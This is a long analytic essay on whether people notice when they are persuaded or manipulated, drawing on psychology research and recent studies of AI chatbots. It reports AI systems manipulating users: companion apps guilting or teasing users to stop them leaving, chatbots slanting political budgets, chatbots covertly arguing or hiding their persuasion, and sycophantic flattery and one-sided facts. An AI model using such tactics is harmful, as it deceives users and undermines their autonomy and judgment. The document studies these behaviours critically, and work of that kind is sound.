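The researchers used the same items for every measure. In their first experiment, 65 psychology students in New Zealand rated six statements about gun control from 1 to 7 and guessed their classmates' ratings. A week later, the students read an article opposing gun control. They then rated the statements four more times, giving their own current views, their own views before reading, and their guesses of their classmates' views at both points. The researchers could then subtract these ratings to calculate actual change, perceived change in oneself and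 perceived change in others, all in the same units.

The second and third experiments each used an article about fossil fuels, one defending them and the other opposing them, and a control group who read nothing. In the table, "measured change" for the first experiment is the difference from the students' earlier ratings, and for the other two it is the difference from the control group.

| Message | Measured change | Perceived change in oneself | Perceived change in others |
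|---|---|---|---|
| Against gun control | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| For fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Against fossil fuels | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

In every experiment, participants underestimated how much the message had changed their own opinions, even when they might have been proud to agree with it. Their estimates for other people did not differ significantly from the measured change. Most of the third-person effect in these experiments therefore seems to come from people misjudging themselves, which fits the evidence that they misremember their earlier opinions.

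The first experiment had no control group, so some of the change may have come from students thinking about guns during the week. The students may also have taken "before reading the material" to mean a few minutes earlier, in which case they were partly right to report little change. Random assignment avoids these problems in the other two experiments, but most groups had fewer than 50 people, so the measured change is imprecise. In the second experiment, the published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9 for the measured change of 0.51. That interval includes the participants' own estimate of 0.18. The paper's significance tests appear to treat the 0.51 as exact.

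The same pattern in three experiments is still decent evidence that people underestimate the effect on themselves. It is weaker evidence that they judge the effect on others accurately, because small studies often fail to detect real differences. Even if participants were right about how much others' opinions had changed, they were wrong about what those opinions were to begin with. Before reading anything, the students guessed that their classmates would average 3.75 on the gun scale, but the class average was 2.67.

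### The bias blind spot

People feel less susceptible than others even when there is no particular message to remember, so misremembering their old opinions can't fully explain the feeling. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight common biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated how much they and the average American showed each bias, from 1 to 9. The ratings averaged 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

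Students at a selective university might be less biased than the average American, so the researchers repeated the survey with 30 students who compared themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank but did not disappear (5.05 against 5.85), although only four of the eight biases differed significantly on their own. The second survey also included procrastination, fear of public speaking, and underestimating how long tasks take. Students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, though the difference could be due to chance.

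Pronin and her colleagues think this is because people notice these three failings, either at the time or when the deadline passes. If so, people should have a large blind spot for well-hidden manipulation and a small one for crude manipulation. But the biases people rarely notice in themselves also tend to be more embarrassing. Six raters scored 16 biases on both properties, and the scores had a correlation of 0.49, so it is hard to tell how much of the blind spot comes from vanity.

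Telling people about the problem didn't help much. In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read how the tendency to do so could have affected them, but still insisted that their ratings were accurate. In another study, participants who had just passed or failed a test judged the test's quality. They saw self-serving bias in another participant's judgment but not in their own, although both were similarly self-serving.

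Psychologists have proposed that the blind spot arises because people judge themselves and others on different evidence. Suppose a friend sees an advert for a phone and buys that phone a week later. We know that advertising works and we can see what the friend did, so we conclude that the advert influenced them. When we buy the phone ourselves, we look for a memory of being swayed. Instead we remember comparing the cameras and liking the price, so we conclude that the advert didn't influence us.

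*Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007) supports this account. Participants gave more weight to introspection than to behaviour when judging bias in themselves, but not when judging it in others, and they believed that introspection deserved this weight. Pronin's review, *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, adds a second cause, which is people's conviction that they see things as they are. Someone who thinks a chatbot's argument is correct has no reason to look for another explanation of why they accepted it.

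People show the same asymmetry when they judge social influence, which is closer to manipulation than most of the biases in the surveys. In five studies, Pronin, Berger and Molouki's *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep* (2007) found that people see others as more conforming than themselves in matters ranging from consumer purchases to political views. Here too, the researchers attributed the difference partly to people focusing more on their own thoughts than on their own behaviour, and not only to a wish to look good.

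It is reasonable for people to consult their own thoughts, which can be good evidence that someone tried to influence them. The mistake is to treat finding no memory of being swayed as evidence that they weren't.

### Showing people that they were fooled

If people trust introspection too much, evidence of their own behaviour might persuade them that they are vulnerable. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, using adverts that relied on authority figures. They taught participants to distinguish experts from people with no relevant expertise, such as a model posing as a professional. Afterwards, participants found the adverts with real experts more persuasive and the others less persuasive, so the training had not simply made them suspicious of every advert.

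The training worked best when it also showed participants that they had been fooled themselves. This increased their resistance to illegitimate appeals more than merely telling them that they were vulnerable. Participants wrote down how convincing they found an advert before learning that its authority figure was not a real expert, so those who had been convinced had a written record of it. The result fits the introspection account, because a written answer is behavioural evidence about oneself that is hard to explain away.

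Researchers could use this method to study AI persuasion by showing participants their ratings from before and after a conversation. This would correct participants' memory of what they used to think, but it wouldn't establish whether the chatbot caused the change. Researchers would also have to ask the main questions before showing the ratings, because people who have just learned that they were fooled will probably be quicker to report manipulation. Becoming more resistant to adverts doesn't mean that people have become better at judging whether an earlier one influenced them.

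### Asking about other people instead

Douglas and Sutton found that participants' estimates for themselves came to 16%, 35% and 61% of the measured change, while their estimates for others came to 73%, 106% and 123%. In these experiments, a researcher without a control group would have got a more accurate estimate by asking about others. Multiplying the self-estimates by a fixed number would not have corrected them, because the first needed multiplying by about six and the third by less than two.

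But the three messages had almost the same effect, so we can't tell whether people's estimates of the effect on others would change if the true effect did. In all three experiments, someone who guessed half a point without seeing the message would have been closer to the true effect than the participants were. The participants may have relied on a general idea of how much an article influences people, which happened to be about right.

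This matters when researchers compare persuaders. For example, an experiment might test two chatbots, one that flatters people clumsily and one that quietly leaves out the evidence against its position. The numbers below are invented and show movement on a 100-point scale.

| Chatbot | Measured change | Perceived change in oneself | Perceived change in others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy flattery | 2 | 1 | 9 |
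| Quiet omission | 10 | 2 | 4 |

The estimates for others average 6.5, close to the true average of 6, but they rank the chatbots in the wrong order. People's estimates for themselves are far too low on average, though they get the order right. Results like these are quite possible. Asking about others can reduce the influence of vanity and bad memory, but someone who didn't notice that evidence was missing can't account for the omission when thinking about other people either.

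The wording of the question also matters. Besides collecting the four sets of ratings, Douglas and Sutton asked participants directly how much the message would influence themselves and others. The gap between the direct answers was related to the gap between the calculated changes in only one of the three experiments (correlations of −0.06, 0.40 and 0.05), so a single question about others may be less accurate than the longer procedure. Another problem is that someone could reasonably answer yes to "Would this manipulate other people?" if they thought it would work on one gullible person in a thousand.

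A better question would ask for a number that researchers can check. In the Princeton shopping experiments, for example, the chatbot that pushed sponsored books changed at least 34 choices in every 100, and the one that also concealed its persuasion changed at least 14. Researchers could ask participants whether they would have picked a different book without the chatbot's arguments, and how many out of 100 similar shoppers would have. If people can judge these effects, the share who say yes about themselves and the average guess about others should both be at least 34% for the first chatbot and clearly lower for the second.

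Even an accurate guess about 100 shoppers can't replace what the person being persuaded knows about their own case, such as whether they wanted the insurance chatbot to bring up their father's illness.

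## Why successful manipulation often goes unnoticed

Even people with perfect memories and no vanity might not report manipulation reliably, for either of two reasons. Some philosophers hold that manipulation is hidden by definition, so a person who sees it is not being manipulated. No experiment could refute this, because it is a claim about what the word means. Others argue that people resist manipulation when they notice it, so the attempts that succeed are mostly the ones that go unnoticed. This is a causal claim, and it seems to be true of some kinds of manipulation and false of others.

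### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. It counts an influence as covert if people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision. Strictly speaking, manipulators succeed only if the target doesn't know what they are doing.

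*Online Manipulation* (2019), by the same three authors, gives an example that fits this definition. Journalists found that Facebook allowed advertisers to target vulnerable teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". A teenager can see the advert but can't see that it appeared because of their mood.

The definition also separates manipulation from coercion, where a mugger needs the victim to see the knife, and from rational persuasion, where someone with a good argument has no need to hide it. But if the definition is right, nobody can correctly report that they are being manipulated while the manipulation is working. They could only report it afterwards, if they found out.

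Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* rejects the definition because some manipulation is open. In one case, which comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, knowing this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. In another, an employee openly tempts a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic to drink, so that she will lose a promotion to him. In a third, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly what the advertisers are doing, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

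These cases are fairly convincing, and Klenk lists several other philosophers, including Robert Noggle, who have questioned whether manipulation must be covert. Most people would probably say that Janice's father is manipulating her, though one could argue that he is pressuring her instead. The British adults who rated conversational techniques for Muir and colleagues also didn't treat covertness as the distinguishing feature of manipulation.

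Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. Under the definition, the salesman did not manipulate this buyer, even though the same appeal would count as manipulation if it had worked on a less alert one. Klenk worries that this could lead governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators. This objection is weaker than his cases, because we can say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed. Klenk considers a version of the definition that covers attempts, but points out that Susser and colleagues require success.

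Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. Janice's father fits this description if he chose guilt because it works, whether or not it would help her see what is dangerous about New York. Klenk's account covers what manipulators do and leaves open what it is to be manipulated. It also means that targets must judge something different, namely how much the persuader cares about giving reasons. People may already do this to some extent, since Dekker found that Dutch respondents who thought a campaign was indifferent to giving reasons also tended to find it manipulative.

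If Klenk is right, whether successful manipulation goes unnoticed depends on what people do when they notice it. Janice, for example, noticed the manipulation but cancelled her trip anyway.

### Why noticing might lead to resistance

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel their freedom is threatened are motivated to restore it. They may get angry with whoever is threatening it, reject the message or do the opposite of what it recommends. Dillard and Shen turned this into a model in which the threat produces reactance, which makes the message less persuasive. They measure the threat with four questionnaire items. Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis supported treating reactance as a single reaction made up of anger and counterarguing.

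Manipulation that people notice should often provoke this reaction, but not always. Someone can recognise flattery and enjoy it without feeling that it threatens their freedom.

The disclosure card in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment halved persuasion, but participants' responses didn't look much like reactance. Compared with people who had learned only that they were talking to an AI, those who saw the chatbot's instructions counterargued 0.49 points more on a 7-point scale. Their anger barely rose and stayed near the bottom of the scale. They seem to have thought harder about the arguments without feeling especially threatened. The researchers measured counterarguing after the change in attitude, so they can't establish that counterarguing caused the drop in persuasion.

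Warnings can also make people resist influence that isn't manipulative. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a misconception they held about economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. A short message saying that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party reduced persuasion by 28%. Since these participants were resisting a correction, resistance alone doesn't show that people have detected anything real. General warnings apparently work too, judging by the title of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). Its second study compared a general warning, the same warning with information about the chatbot's specific motives, and no warning, which can help show how much knowing the motive matters.

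All these experiments gave people information they might not have worked out for themselves. Someone who only finds a chatbot a bit pushy has far less information, so noticing something unaided could have a much smaller effect.

### How resistance changes who reports manipulation

If noticing makes people resist, those who were successfully manipulated will report it less often than everyone else. Suppose that a chatbot tries to manipulate 1,000 people and 20% of them notice. It persuades 20% of those who notice and 60% of those who don't. Assume that everyone who notices says so.

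| | Persuaded | Not persuaded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Did not notice | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

Of the 520 people the chatbot persuaded, 40 (7.7%) report manipulation, compared with 160 (33%) of the 480 it failed to persuade. The unpersuaded group is more than four times as likely to report manipulation, although the chatbot treated everyone the same way.

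The general rule is easiest to see with odds:

odds of having noticed, among the persuaded = odds of having noticed, overall × (success rate among those who noticed / success rate among those who didn't)

In this example, the overall odds that a person noticed the manipulation are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Multiplying by the ratio of the success rates, 20/60, gives odds of 1 to 12 among the persuaded, so one persuaded person in 13, or 7.7%, would report manipulation. If the success rates were equal, 20% of both the persuaded and the unpersuaded would report it. If the chatbot did better with people who noticed, the persuaded would report it more often than the unpersuaded.

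In this example, 80% of the complaints come from people on whom the manipulation failed, so a developer who investigated only complaints would learn mostly about failed attempts. If the developer instead interviewed only the people who changed their minds, they would find that almost nobody had noticed any manipulation and might wrongly conclude that little had occurred.

Suppose the developer then changes the chatbot so that only 5% notice, and the success rates among those who notice and those who don't stay the same. Complaints fall from 200 to 50, while the number of people it persuades rises from 520 to 580.

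The table doesn't prove that noticing manipulation protects people, though. Sceptical people may be both better at noticing it and harder to persuade, which would produce the same results even if noticing had no effect. In that case, teaching other people to notice manipulation wouldn't make them harder to manipulate. To find out, researchers have to randomly vary what people know, as the disclosure experiments did. Some of the 520 would also have come to agree with the chatbot without any manipulation, so they had less to report.

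### People who recognise bias and follow it anyway

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, found no sign that people who noticed a chatbot's bias were influenced less by it. They recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to talk with a chatbot that had a hidden liberal slant, a hidden conservative slant or no slant. Participants gave opinions on obscure topics such as covenant marriage, and divided a city's spare funds between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Their answers moved towards the chatbot's side, often even when that side wasn't their own. For example, Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot moved an average of 5.7% of the budget away from education and gave 5.5% more of the budget to veterans' services.

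About half of the people who used a biased chatbot identified it as biased when asked afterwards, according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*. They were influenced just as much as those who hadn't noticed the bias.

This comparison was not randomised, and Fisher and colleagues treat it as correlational. Participants may have recognised the bias only when the question made them think about it, after they had settled their budgets. More slanted replies would also have been both easier to notice and more persuasive, which could hide a real benefit from noticing. With only about 100 people on each side of the comparison, a modest benefit could easily go undetected.

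But the result is plausible. The biased chatbots used no more persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, than the neutral one. According to PsyPost, their bias lay in how they framed the issues. Like the people warned about biased writing assistants, participants who spotted the slant still had to decide how much to correct for it. They also needed a budget, and the chatbot had already given them one.

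### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners, provide an example of blatant manipulation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, and the researchers collected 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers coded the replies for emotional manipulation. They found it in an average of 37% of replies across five of the apps, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, and in none of the replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish.

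The researchers then had 1,161 people talk with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye to it. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending with one of these replies. They rated how manipulative it was and said whether they would consider giving up the app.

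| Reply to the farewell | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to give up the app, 0–100 (other participants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hints at something left to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer before they leave | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60.2 |
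| Complains that they are leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Begs them to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer than a neutral goodbye. The hint worked best and, unlike the grab, didn't make readers want to give up the app more. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that such tactics may prolong use without users noticing them.

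Their own data don't quite support this, since readers rated all five replies, including the hint, as more manipulative than the neutral one. Readers who saw more manipulation were generally more inclined to abandon the app, but something about the hint seems to have cancelled this out. So people may recognise a tactic like this and not mind it much. Because the ratings came from people who had only read about the conversation, we also can't tell whether the participants who stayed had noticed the tactic while it was working on them.

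The chats contain some evidence that people noticed the manipulation. The researchers coded 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to a manipulative farewell. Nearly a third of those whose companion had "grabbed" them reacted negatively, with remarks such as "Are you threatening me?" After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of the farewell on Reddit, where other participants described their companions as clingy or possessive.

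These complaints counted as engagement. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words, though not why they stayed longer. This is consistent with reactance theory, because arguing with a chatbot is one way to reassert your freedom to leave it. Participants may also have stayed out of politeness. Across the five tactics, about 43% of those who replied were polite, and one participant reassured a companion that said it feared being alone.

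Whether these tactics succeeded depends on their purpose. If an app earns money from time and messages, an angry reply is worth as much as a friendly one, at least that day. But three-quarters of the people who replied repeated that they wanted to leave, so the tactics did more to delay people than to change their minds. The most blatant tactics might also drive users away later, if people act on the intentions they reported.

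The hint seems to have worked through curiosity. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it made participants more curious than a neutral goodbye did, but no more likely to expect to enjoy continuing. It worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it didn't depend on a long relationship. Someone could recognize "I want to say one more thing" as a ploy and still be curious to hear the rest.

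### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive conversation changed attitudes much more than eight weeks of hidden persuasion. If people resisted persuasion only when they noticed it, the hidden arguments should have done better. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had the open conversation. The hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers.

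The two groups encountered very different amounts of argument. Everyone assigned to the open conversation was meant to discuss the policy, while people with the stealth chatbot heard its case only if they happened to raise the subject, and many people could use a chatbot for eight weeks without mentioning economic policy. Suppose that a hidden conversation is exactly as persuasive as an open one, and that each person has either one full conversation about the policy or none. Then

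0.034 / 0.36 ≈ 0.09

so the stealth result is what we would expect if about 9% of people had such a conversation. If far more than 9% did, hidden arguments must have been weaker per conversation, perhaps because the chatbot could only slip in a remark or two. If fewer did, they may have been stronger. Timing could matter as well, since the open conversation came at the end and its effect may have had less time to fade.

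The experiment compares two ways of using a chatbot, so the difference in exposure is part of what it measures. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because real chatbots can't force their users into a persuasive conversation. That seems right for a chatbot that tries to persuade only when its subject comes up, but it is less reassuring about shopping or personal advice, where users raise the subject themselves.

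The size of the stealth effect doesn't show whether people noticed the attempt. The effect would be tiny if they saw through the arguments and dismissed them, but also if they never heard any. The open conversation is more informative because it worked well even though its purpose wasn't hidden. People can recognise that someone wants to persuade them and still be persuaded, especially if the arguments are good.

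Measuring attitudes against a control group also avoids relying on people to notice manipulation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence that AI persuasion works in the real world, despite its strength in studies. If that evidence had to come from people who felt manipulated, its absence would barely support his view, for the reasons in the 1,000-person example. Kalla's result supports it much better.

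### When noticing protects people

Noticing manipulation should protect people most when it corrects a false belief that the manipulation depends on. A made-up deadline stops working once the customer knows it is made up, and praise for a book is much less persuasive once the reader learns that the shop is paid to promote it. People also need time to reconsider and some idea of what to do instead. When these conditions hold, the people who report manipulation will mostly be those who escaped it, as in the selection example.

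Noticing manipulation may make little difference when the influence doesn't depend on the target being unaware of it. Janice's guilt is just as unpleasant after she has worked out why her father is provoking it. Noticing may also make little difference when people know that advice is slanted but can't tell by how much, as with the biased budget chatbots, or when they notice the manipulation only after they have decided.

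Noticing a tactic can also be positively related to its success. Sometimes noticing provokes the behaviour the manipulator wants, as with the angry replies to companion apps. Stronger tactics can also simply be easier to see. Suppose that 40% of people notice a blatant tactic, which works on 40% of them and on 80% of the others. It persuades 64% of people. A subtler tactic that only 10% notice, and that works on 20% of those and 40% of the others, persuades 38%. With both tactics, people who notice are half as likely to give in, yet the tactic that draws more reports is also more effective. The Princeton experiments fit this pattern. When Salvi and colleagues told chatbots to conceal their persuasion from shoppers, both detection and sales fell.

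A study that compares tactics can find that more successful ones draw more reports of manipulation, even if, among people who met the same tactic, those it worked on report manipulation less often. The comparison between tactics is relevant to a developer who wants to know which of two chatbots manipulates more, and total reports may be of some use there. The comparison between people matters more for judging whether a particular user was manipulated.

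## How agreement with the conclusion shapes the feeling of manipulation

Two people can notice the same tactic and disagree about whether it was manipulative, sometimes because only one of them approves of its purpose. This makes different people's ratings hard to compare. Ratings from people who were persuaded are also hard to trust, because they already agree with the conclusion by the time they give a rating.

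### The same nudge for opposite ends

In *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) tested how politics affects people's views of nudges, which critics often call manipulative. Nudges are policies that steer behaviour without limiting choices or changing financial incentives much, such as automatically enrolling employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out.

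In the first experiment, American adults read neutral descriptions of five nudges, each with a randomly chosen example of its use. One nudge was to tell people how others behave in the same situation. Some participants read that this could get more people on low incomes to claim food assistance, and others that it could get more people on high incomes to claim a tax break. The researchers then asked participants to put the example aside and judge the technique in general. Both liberals and conservatives judged a technique more favourably when the example had matched their own politics.

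The second experiment also kept the policy the same. Everyone read about a real law that encouraged automatic enrolment in pensions, but some were told that the Bush administration had enforced it and others that the Obama administration had. Both administrations had in fact enforced it. In the last two experiments, public officials judged automatic enrolment after being given either a liberal or a conservative example.

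The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more favourably people at each end of the political scale were expected to judge a nudge when the example or sponsor matched their politics.

| Participants | What varied | Very liberal | Very conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462 adults | Policy goal | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 355 adults | President | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 107 senior state and local officials | Policy goal | 0.73 | 0.85 |
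| 48 city mayors | Policy goal | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The evidence is strongest for the first experiment. The result for the mayors was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.079). The second experiment left out 73 people who already knew about the law, and its p-value rises from 0.05 to 0.12 if they are included.

For participants in the first two experiments who judged nudges without a partisan example or sponsor, politics had almost no relation to their answers (correlations of 0.00 and −0.06), so liberals and conservatives don't seem to have had different principles about nudging. Libertarians did object to nudges on principle, but when there was an example, people's views of the policy goal (correlation of 0.30) predicted their answers better than libertarianism did (−0.10).

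"Manipulative" was only one of six items in the score. The others asked whether the technique was ethical, unethical or coercive, and whether people supported or opposed it. Answers to the six items were closely correlated, so ratings of manipulation probably shifted too, but the published figures don't show by how much. Participants were judging policies for the general public, and might have answered differently about a nudge that had influenced them.

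### Judging the same evidence differently

Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that people replace a hard question, whether a technique is acceptable, with an easier one, whether they like its purpose. Two older experiments show how people can do something similar while believing they are judging the evidence.

For *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. The researchers varied which method was paired with which result. Students on each side found the study that supported their view more convincing and better conducted, a tendency called biased assimilation. The students also said their views had grown stronger, but Wolfe and Williams found that people's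 reports of their own attitude change are unreliable.

Someone talking with a chatbot could likewise find a statistic informative when it supports their view, but see a similar statistic against their view as cherry-picking.

Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed the same television coverage of the 1982 Beirut massacre to pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers. Each group thought the coverage was biased against its side, partly because the groups had different ideas of what fair coverage would include. Each group also remembered more negative than positive references to its own side. Within both groups, people who knew more about the crisis perceived more bias.

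Researchers could correct participants' faulty memories by giving them a transcript, but that wouldn't change participants' ideas of fairness. Those ideas matter most when a persuader misleads by leaving things out. People who agree with a one-sided case may not think anything important is missing.

### Asking people after they have changed their minds

People in these experiments had opinions before they saw the material, but a chatbot that persuades someone changes their opinion before the researcher asks for a rating. Suppose a woman opposes a new road until a chatbot wins her over with a misleading traffic forecast. If a researcher then asks whether the chatbot manipulated her, she will judge the forecast as a supporter of the road, and will rate the chatbot as less manipulative than she would have as an opponent.

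A simple model shows when this would matter:

change in rating = v − c × e

Here v is how much the tactics raise the manipulation rating because people notice them, e is how far they move people towards the chatbot's position, and c is how much each point of extra agreement lowers the rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that v is 0.5 on a 7-point scale and c is 0.02 for each point on a 100-point measure of agreement. Tactics that shift opinion by 10 points would then raise the rating by 0.3, but a 40-point shift would lower the rating by 0.3, so people would rate the chatbot as less manipulative than if it had used no tactics.

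We can't estimate c from the experiments on nudges, because they relied on political views that people already held. Someone who has just changed their mind may be less inclined to excuse arguments for their new view, which would make c smaller.

### Separating the explanations

Suppose a study finds that people who end up agreeing with a chatbot rate it as less manipulative. Three things could explain this, possibly all at once. These people may have agreed all along and so never looked at the chatbot's arguments critically. The people who noticed manipulation may have resisted it and so ended up disagreeing. Or the chatbot may have persuaded people, and their new agreement made its tactics seem acceptable.

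Researchers can deal with the first explanation by recording opinions beforehand and comparing people who started with the same opinion. This matters because people who start out opposed give higher manipulation ratings, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data showed. Adjusting for final opinions as well would not settle the other two explanations, because noticing manipulation may have affected those opinions.

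Researchers can also randomly assign the direction of the message, having the chatbot argue for the road with half the participants and against it with the others, using the same tactics. If supporters of the road are simply more trusting than opponents, they should give lower manipulation ratings in both cases. If agreement shapes the ratings, supporters should give lower ratings than opponents when the chatbot favours the road and higher ratings when it argues against it. Fisher and colleagues' experiment with liberal and conservative chatbots used this design, so it could test whether members of each party were quicker to recognise bias against their own side.

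Keeping the tactics the same is harder with a chatbot than with a printed description of a nudge, because the chatbot writes new replies for each person. Researchers could use fixed messages, or check afterwards that the tactics were equally common whichever side the chatbot argued for.

Randomly assigning which side the chatbot argues for shows how much prior agreement matters, but not whether agreement the chatbot has just produced has the same effect. To test that, researchers could try to change people's opinions back before asking for a rating, by having a random half of the participants read good arguments for the other side after the conversation. If their opinions moved back and their manipulation ratings rose, their agreement had probably been lowering the ratings. The arguments shouldn't mention the chatbot or expose its errors, because learning about those errors might also raise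 the ratings.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophantic AI systems flatter their users or agree with them more than is warranted. Users who already think they are right may never disagree with such a system, so they have little reason to look for manipulation.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being someone in a conflict whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

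People who received the sycophantic replies rated themselves one to two points more in the right on a 7-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies as 9% to 15% higher in quality. Many described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper, participants mentioned objectivity about as often when the AI had criticised them, so these comments would not have helped anyone tell sycophantic replies from critical ones.

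In the experiment that asked about objectivity directly, people who considered the adviser more objective were also more affected by sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues conclude that perceived objectivity makes sycophancy more harmful. But participants could judge the adviser only after reading its reply, so some may have thought it objective because it had convinced them.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots across three experiments. Chatbots that agreed with participants made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants saw the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and the ones that disagreed as highly biased.

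The researchers also found that one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation drove people's enjoyment. A user who got tired of the compliments and asked the chatbot to stop giving them could therefore still be misled by its choice of facts.

Even people who aren't vain can be misled in this way. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that even a rational person can become very sure of a belief if an AI picks examples to fit it. In an accompanying experiment, participants tried to discover a rule about numbers. Of those given random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the rate among those who used an ordinary GPT chatbot. Examples chosen to fit a wrong guess can all be correct, so checking them one by one wouldn't reveal the problem.

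Ratings of a chatbot can also differ when there is no clear difference in how often people change their minds. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy topics with one of four versions of a chatbot. The version told to put accuracy before agreement averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. People also trusted the accuracy-focused version less than the ordinary one (3.73 against 4.26). Yet participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions.

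People became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary version, so they may have trusted the accurate version less partly because it gave them doubts. But its instructions could have changed its tone as well as how often it agreed, and the study can't separate the two. The ordinary version was already fairly sycophantic, and making it more sycophantic didn't significantly improve its ratings.

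These studies measured judgments such as trust, quality and bias, and asking directly about manipulation might get different answers. People sometimes notice sycophancy. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which people discussed self-driving cars with chatbots that varied in whether they adapted their opinions to the user's and whether they paid compliments. Participants could often sense when a chatbot was trying too hard to please. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some ChatGPT users thought the chatbot's validation made its feedback meaningless, while others welcomed it. Shi and colleagues' participants often missed flattery, so detection probably depends on how crude the flattery is.

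### When critics find real faults

People who dislike a conclusion may also be right about the tactics, because they have more reason to look for faults. One of the invented death penalty studies compared states' murder rates the year before and the year after they adopted the penalty, which is weak evidence because murder rates can change for many other reasons. Students who objected to the comparison because they disliked the result had still found a real flaw, and those who liked the result may have missed it.

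This explanation works less well for the nudges. Everyone read the same descriptions and was told to ignore the example, so disliking the example shouldn't have helped anyone see a flaw in the technique. Still, an unwelcome example might remind people that their political opponents can use the technique too, which is a fair reason to worry about it.

Closer scrutiny could explain some of the ratings in Cheng and colleagues' live conversations. The critical chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Participants who gave it low ratings may have noticed, correctly, that it wasn't judging their case on its merits.

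The researchers had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. So we can't tell how much people liked agreement and how much they disliked being condemned. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) has a better design for separating these, with agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots in two of its studies.

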